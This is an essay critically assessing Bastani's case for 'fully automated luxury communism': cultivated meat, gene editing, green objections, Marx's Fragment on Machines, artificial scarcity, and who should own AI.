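A case from 2025 is more encouraging for Bastani. Doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a gene editor that they and their colleagues had designed in about six months for his mutation. They delivered it by infusion, without removing cells or giving chemotherapy. If researchers can reuse most of such a treatment and change only the genetic instructions, the next one should cost much less. Regulators would have to allow small changes to the instructions without a full set of new trials.

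Gene editing would also not remove many causes of illness. Resilience's *Redwashing Capital* (2019) criticises Bastani for locating disease inside the body, and mentions the poisoned water of Flint, Michigan, where residents needed new pipes. Ageing is even harder to treat, because it does not come from a single faulty gene like the one Casgevy works around.

### Food

Bastani looks forward to a 3D printer that can "print" steaks, bacon and even a leg of lamb. The technology behind this is cultivated meat, which is made by growing animal cells in steel tanks of nutrient liquid. The first cultivated burger, which the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented in London in 2013, cost about €250,000. Costs have fallen enormously since then, but they started too high for commercial sale.

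Humbird (2021) estimated in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* that even a large, mature plant would spend about $37 on each kilogram of cells, more than ten times the wholesale price of chicken. The cells need purified sugars and amino acids, and the tanks have to stay sterile because bacteria grow far faster than animal cells and would take over. Sales are small as a result, and the frozen chicken that Good Meat began selling in a Singapore shop in 2024 was only 3% cultured meat, with most of the rest plant protein.

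Some governments have approved cultivated meat and others have banned it. Singapore approved the first product in 2020, and the United States approved chicken from Good Meat and Upside Foods in 2023. Upside Foods was called Memphis Meats when Bastani praised it. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and by the end of 2025 seven US states, starting with Florida and Alabama, had passed permanent or temporary bans. These bans protect livestock farmers, although cultivated meat is not yet cheap enough to threaten them. Repealing the bans would help the industry find customers, but it would not make the nutrients cheaper.

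### The ecological objections

Bastani's green critics would object even if all five forecasts came true. Dale says Bastani assumes that solar power displaces fossil fuels, when it may simply be used in addition to them. Mariqueo-Russell and Read make the same argument in *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, noting that global emissions had reached record levels while renewables were growing. They also dispute Bastani's use of Britain as a success story. He writes that British energy consumption has fallen by 2% a year since the turn of the millennium. They reply that Britain has moved much of its production abroad, and that once imports are included its carbon footprint has shrunk by between 0.5% and 1% a year at best. Their figure measures carbon and his measures energy, but the correction matters because a country can reduce its domestic energy use by importing goods such as steel instead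 of making them.

Mariqueo-Russell and Read are less convincing when they call rare earths the key components of solar technology. Ordinary silicon panels contain none, though many wind turbines use them in magnets. They also question luxury itself, arguing that beyond a certain level more wealth does not make people report greater happiness, and that Bastani neglects community and friendship. He could answer that free time, which friendship needs, is a large part of what he is offering.

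In *The Revival of Utopian Socialism and the Productive Forces of Capital*, the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito (2023) argues that Bastani's future is too much like the present, with everyone still driving electric SUVs, replacing smartphones every two years and eating cultured hamburgers. Saito also denies that a socialist government could put capitalist technology to better use. He argues that employers have designed much of it to separate those who plan the work from those who carry it out, so under state ownership a bureaucracy would give the orders instead. He borrows the philosopher André Gorz's distinction between "open" technologies, which help people cooperate, and "locking" ones, which bind users to a supplier or a boss. Saito thinks a free society would have to abandon many locking technologies, even if it produced less.

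Gibson and Empson, in *A Review of Marx in the Anthropocene*, reject the stronger part of this. They point out that in 1881 Marx still hoped Russian peasant communes would adopt large-scale machine farming developed under capitalism. Whatever Marx thought, Saito's claim is more convincing for some machines than for others. Software that times a warehouse worker's every movement has control built into it. A solar panel on a roof works the same way whoever owns it, and it can free a household from its electricity supplier.

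In a passage IEET quotes, Bastani replies that the greens confuse consumption under "fossil capitalism", amid "commuting, ubiquitous advertising, bullshit jobs and built-in obsolescence", with the good life under extreme supply. This addresses part of Saito's complaint. A phone that lasts ten years provides the same service as five that last two years each, with far less mining, and people who no longer commute need less fuel.

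It doesn't resolve the rest, because Bastani also promises lives like those of billionaires. Large houses and frequent long flights use land, materials and energy even without advertising. Timing is also a problem. According to Dale, the book allows ten or twenty years from 2019 to deal with climate breakdown. Asteroid metal will not arrive by then, so the switch to clean energy has to happen within the earthly limits that Bastani wants to escape.

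## Can capitalism cope with abundance?

Even if all five of Bastani's forecasts came true, he would still have to explain why capitalism could not survive cheap energy, medicine and food when it has survived cheap cloth and iron. He claims that abundance will break capitalism, because firms cannot profit from goods that cost nothing to copy. He also claims that capitalism wastes abundance, because firms protect their profits by restricting access to goods that could be almost free. Evidence of this waste does not show that capitalism will collapse, because a wasteful system can last for centuries.

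### The Fragment on Machines

Bastani starts from the "Fragment on Machines", a short passage in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858. The notebooks did not appear in German until 1939 or in English until 1973, which Bastani thinks is why twentieth-century communists made so little of them. He takes from the Fragment his view that competition keeps firms automating, first single tasks and then whole jobs. In the process, capital "quite unintentionally" reduces the labour in each product to a minimum, which Marx calls the condition of labour's emancipation.

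Marx adds that capital does so only to get "a maximum of labour in the maximum number of such objects". Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a week at ten hours each, and a new machine halves the time per chair. The workers could make the same 100 chairs in 500 hours and go home early, or make 200 chairs in the original 1,000 hours. Marx expects the owner to choose the 200 chairs. Bastani finds the same expectation in *Technology and Unemployment*, a 1987 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which held that growing output would outweigh the labour saved on each unit, and welcomed it.

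This part of the Fragment supports the claim about waste, since capitalism turns saved time into more goods instead of more leisure. But it gives no reason to expect a collapse, and a workshop that sells 200 chairs may be doing very well. Elsewhere in the Fragment, Marx goes further and writes that production for exchange breaks down once society's shared knowledge, the "general intellect", matters more to production than hours of labour. Bastani's case for collapse depends on this idea, which he connects with Drucker's knowledge society.

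### The profit problem

Dale summarises that case as a contradiction in which competition drives down the price of information, now the key input, and so cuts off the profits that keep capitalism running. The firm in the earlier example could never recover the £1,000,000 it spent on its program if rivals were free to sell copies for 1p.

The firm needs a period in which others cannot undercut it. If that period lasts T months and the firm sells q copies a month at price p with a marginal cost of c, it recovers its fixed cost F only if T × q × (p − c) is at least F. With a fixed cost of £1 million and a marginal cost of £0.01, a firm that sells 100,000 copies a month at £1.01 each earns £100,000 a month above its marginal costs and needs ten months to recover the fixed cost. If a free equivalent appears after six months, the firm is £400,000 short.

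Firms lengthen that period through artificial scarcity, a shortage that a law or a seller creates where more could be supplied at little cost. Patents and copyright create it by law. According to the Contretemps review *Les promesses du futur*, Bastani credits Romer with foreseeing that firms could also create it by building monopolies on private systems, as Apple later did. Bastani's other examples are Netflix and Spotify, which charge rent for access to a whole library because the price of any single film or song has become negligible.

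In one of the six short stories that open the book, the authorities seize a gene-edited dog from a man called Doug because it is counterfeit. A counterfeit dog may be perfectly healthy, but the objection concerns rights in its genetic code. If most of a product's value comes to lie in its instructions, as Bastani expects, owners of information could make similar claims over seeds, medicines and the cells used to grow cultivated meat.

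Bastani doesn't think artificial scarcity can last. According to Featherstone, Bastani thinks digital code is too easy to reproduce for capitalists to restrict these goods for very long, despite intellectual property law.

### Will abundance break capitalism?

Romer offered a solution to the profit problem in 1990. In his model, an inventor patents a design, a firm sells the product above marginal cost, and the margin pays for the research. The model's patents never expire, but real ones usually last about twenty years, after which anyone can use the design. Economists therefore defend patents as a temporary monopoly that pays for invention. On this view, artificial scarcity is a normal part of capitalism, and having more of it in an economy full of information doesn't mean the system is failing.

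*Fully Automated Luxury Communism—A Review*, written by a free-market economist for Quillette, calls the idea that capitalism can't cope with extreme supply "absurd". Supermarkets sell hundreds of once-expensive products for very little and make their money on volume. Google and Facebook charge users nothing and have made their founders some of the richest people in the world. Online booking ruined travel agents and streaming ruined DVD rental, but the reviewer thinks Bastani mistakes the failure of particular business models for a threat to the whole system.

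The supermarket example misses Bastani's point, because a tin of beans has a marginal cost and a shop can charge a little more than that. Google is a better example, since it gives away an information good and sells advertisers people's attention, which remains scarce. Advertising can't pay for everything, because advertisers need products of their own to sell at a profit. Still, the history of music supports the reviewer, since easy copying changed how the industry charges without ending its profits. Napster let people copy songs for nothing in 1999, and more than 25 years later millions of people pay for Spotify.

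AI is a harder test, because it is the technology Bastani has most in mind. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, or about 56 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Much of what it sells is therefore information, embodied in silicon. A rival that copied that information would also need the legal right to use it, software to match, and space in an overbooked chip factory.

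Companies that sell AI models have less protection. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that a model has learned, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The best of these models trail the leading ones by only some months, so T in the formula above is short. The leading companies keep their models on private servers, sell only the answers, and try to release something better before the free models catch up. If each new model costs more to develop than the last, these companies will find it harder to recover the money in time.

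Bastani could fairly cite open-weight models as evidence that artificial scarcity is weakening. But Nvidia's income shows profit moving to another part of the same industry, where supply is limited. That income is also little evidence of whether the model companies will do well, since much of it comes from spending by those companies and their computing suppliers.

### Who would buy what the robots make?

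Bastani also has an argument for collapse that does not depend on copying. As the Contretemps reviewer reads him, he holds that capitalism undermines its own market. Each firm saves money by replacing its workers, but those workers are other firms' customers, so if every firm does it, nobody has the wages to buy the goods. The reviewer objects that this is the simplest of Marxist crisis theories and far from a consensus among Marxists.

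Mason (2026), in *Will AI kill capitalism?*, gives figures that help test the argument. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster, considers an extreme scenario for 2075 in which AI halves the share of GDP going to wages, from 40% to 20%. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for the United States, growth reaches 15% and unemployment 11% by 2030. If output grew by 15% a year for five years while the wage share halved, output would double and total wages would stay about the same. Fewer workers would share those wages, and nearly all the new income would go to owners.

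That would be a very unequal economy, but it would still have customers. Owners could buy luxuries or build more data centres, and governments could tax them and pay everyone else an income. Peter Franklin, a columnist who defends capitalism, suggests in UnHerd's *Does capitalism have an answer to ‘fully automated luxury communism’?* (2017) that the state might have to "seize the means of consumption" while leaving the means of production alone. Demand could still fall short if owners hoarded their gains, but a government could remedy that through redistribution while keeping capitalism in place.

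### Does capitalism waste abundance?

Bastani has better evidence that capitalism causes waste. Suppose a million people buy the program at £1.01, and another two million would have paid 50p. A copy costs 1p to deliver, so each of those two million people misses out on 49p of value that nobody else gains. The total loss is £980,000, nearly as much as the program cost to write.

Subscriptions reduce this kind of waste. A Spotify subscriber pays nothing extra for the next song, so only people who can't or won't pay for the subscription go without. The loss is far more serious when a patent keeps the price of a medicine high, because people who can't afford the drug may lose years of life.

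Romer's model also gives Bastani some support. Each new design makes later inventions easier, but later inventors don't pay for that help, so a market left alone produces too little research. Romer concluded that a government subsidy could help. Taxpayers could pay the £1,000,000 for the program and let everyone use it. The publicly funded laboratories that sequenced the human genome did something similar when they put the data online for anyone to use.

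It is hard to decide which programs to pay for. If a million people pay £1.01 each for this program, they have shown that they want it, whereas free downloads are weaker evidence. The Quillette reviewer argues that publicly funded research may produce the outline of a technology, but that turning it into something customers want takes entrepreneurs and competition. This is a good reason for governments to be careful about what they fund, but a much weaker reason to charge patients a high price for a drug that already exists.

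### Why would the owners share?

Waste gives the public a reason to change the system, but the owners still profit from the system as it is. Featherstone asks why elites with an interest in limiting access would make the new goods available to everybody, when the law already helps them limit it. He finds no real theory of power or class struggle in the book with which to answer this question. Automation may make it harder to answer. Workers have often won concessions by threatening to strike, and that threat means little to an owner who can run the business without them.

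Mueller (2019), in *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, thinks Bastani has left out Marx's argument that employers automate to control their workers as well as to compete. Marx wrote in *Capital* that one could fill a history with inventions made since 1830 to give capital "weapons against the revolts of the working class". Mueller also cites the historian David Noble, who found that the US Air Force promoted automatically controlled machine tools in the 1940s to weaken strikers' hold over production. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, similarly treats AI as the latest stage in a long struggle between capital and labour, and wants a theory that explains why automation takes one form and not another.

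Dale accuses Bastani of turning Marx into a technological determinist, someone who believes that tools decide what kind of society people live in. In Dale's parody, the hand-mill gives you feudalism, the steam-mill gives you capitalism, and "asteroid mining gives you FALC". This overstates what Bastani writes. Bastani says that for Marx the move beyond capitalism "certainly entailed class struggle", along with new ideas, technologies and social relations, and he describes FALC as "a politics rather than some inevitable future". But Featherstone is right that this appeal to political will comes late, around page 242, and fits badly with the theory before it.

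Artificial scarcity leaves Bastani with a dilemma. If it lasts, firms keep making profits and abundance does not end capitalism. If it fails by itself, capitalism ends whatever anyone does, so a political movement seems unnecessary.

Bastani can reply that only the end of capitalism is certain and that people must still fight over what replaces it. The Contretemps reviewer quotes him saying much the same. A collapse could lead to rule by a few owners of machines as easily as to communism, so politics would still matter a great deal. But this reply depends on capitalism collapsing, and the evidence for that is weak.

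A better answer is that artificial scarcity depends on governments. Parliaments write patent law, and the officials who would take Doug's dog work for the state. Voters could therefore end much of this scarcity, and they gain more from doing so as the gap between price and copying cost widens. Accepting this answer makes political action necessary and means abandoning the prediction that abundance will break capitalism. The answer also has limits, since repealing copyright would not open a company's private servers or build a chip factory.

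Mueller doubts that the owners would accept the result, because they have "never let a few elections stand in [their] way". But elected governments have sometimes forced owners to give way. In 1948, Britain's Labour government took over most of the country's hospitals and made treatment free, despite fierce opposition from doctors. Bastani could best answer Featherstone with a history of such victories and the conditions that made them possible.

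### What Bastani would put in place

Bastani proposes gradual change through elections, backed by a permanent movement outside parliament. Universal basic services, free to everyone, would grow step by step to cover the necessities. State-owned local and regional banks would make loans of limited size within their own areas, favouring worker-owned firms and clean energy. Central banks would pay less attention to inflation and more to wages, productivity and affordable housing.

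Bastani models local procurement on Preston in northern England and Cleveland in Ohio, where public institutions such as hospitals and universities try to buy from nearby firms. He would limit bidding for certain contracts to firms that met set conditions, such as being worker-owned or within ten kilometres. The Quillette reviewer asks why, if this enriches Preston, the north of the city shouldn't stop trading with the south. This is a fair objection to the idea that towns get rich by keeping money local, but a weaker one to using public contracts to spread ownership, although the reviewer also expects such a system to lead to patronage and fraud.

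An Abundance Index would replace GDP as the measure of success. According to IEET, it would combine carbon emissions, energy efficiency, progress on basic services, leisure time, health and lifespan, self-reported happiness, and the falling cost of energy, resources and labour. Someone would have to decide how much a year of life counts against a tonne of carbon dioxide. Counting cheaper labour as progress also seems to conflict with having a central bank that aims for higher wages. The two are compatible only if output per worker rises faster than pay, so that the labour in each product costs less while each worker earns more.

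Bastani would keep markets. He draws on the Polish economists Włodzimierz Brus and Kazimierz Łaski, who wanted publicly owned firms to be independent of the state and of one another. In a 2019 interview quoted in Xenogothic's *AGI* (2019), he objected to politicians who cite "the Market" as a reason not to act, and called such deference "no different, fundamentally, to machine control".

The Contretemps reviewer points out that Bastani never mentions expropriation, so the public and cooperative sector would have to grow alongside the existing owners, which is a slow way to deal with the profit problem. A ten-kilometre rule suits school meals better than software, which one firm can supply to the whole world. Universal basic services come closer to solving the problem, because a state that provides medicine to everyone could buy the rights to a treatment outright and then supply it at the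 cost of making it.

### Who should own AI?

Bastani interviewed the journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, in 2025 and again in June 2026. In the first interview, which Coconote's *AI Industry and Society Impact* transcribes, he said he could make sense of the scale of the industry's spending only as a bid for "a monopoly on the most transformational technology since the steam engine". He compared the boom to the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century, and asked what British taxpayers would gain from data centres that use a lot of energy and water but create few jobs. Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life* introduces the second interview with questions about how Elon Musk makes his money, what AI is doing to the economy and what resistance to it is emerging.

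Hao argued that the AI companies have become empires that will erode democracy if nobody restrains them, and that both belief and money drive them. Bastani's remark about monopoly fits his 2019 theory that firms try to restrict access to whatever technology makes plentiful. His comparison with tulips fits less well, because tulip bulbs could not change how people work. He could hold both views if he meant that the technology is important but the shares are overpriced, as with British railways in the 1840s.

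Politicians have begun to propose public ownership of the kind his argument seems to require. Fortune (2026) reports that the US senator Bernie Sanders wants companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pay a one-time tax of 50% on their stock, in shares, to a public fund. This would answer Featherstone's question by compulsion. But a fund that owns half of OpenAI gains when OpenAI charges more, so the public would share the profits of artificial scarcity and have a reason to preserve that scarcity. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects instead that AI is "a weapon of class war from above" and remains one whoever holds the shares.

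To explore how such a struggle might end, Mason built a wargame of Britain with five factions: the state, established companies, workers, the American AI giants and China. He ran it tens of thousands of times and, whatever starting values he chose, "could not make it produce a stable capitalism by 2060". Where the state stayed democratic, it nearly always sided with domestic business and workers against the American companies, even though this meant second-rate AI, and in many runs Britain became post-capitalist.

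Changing the starting values doesn't test the rules, which Mason wrote himself. One rule forces the state to ally with either the established companies or the AI giants once support for centrist democratic government falls below 40%. Different rules might let the state tax the AI companies, pay everyone an income and stay capitalist.
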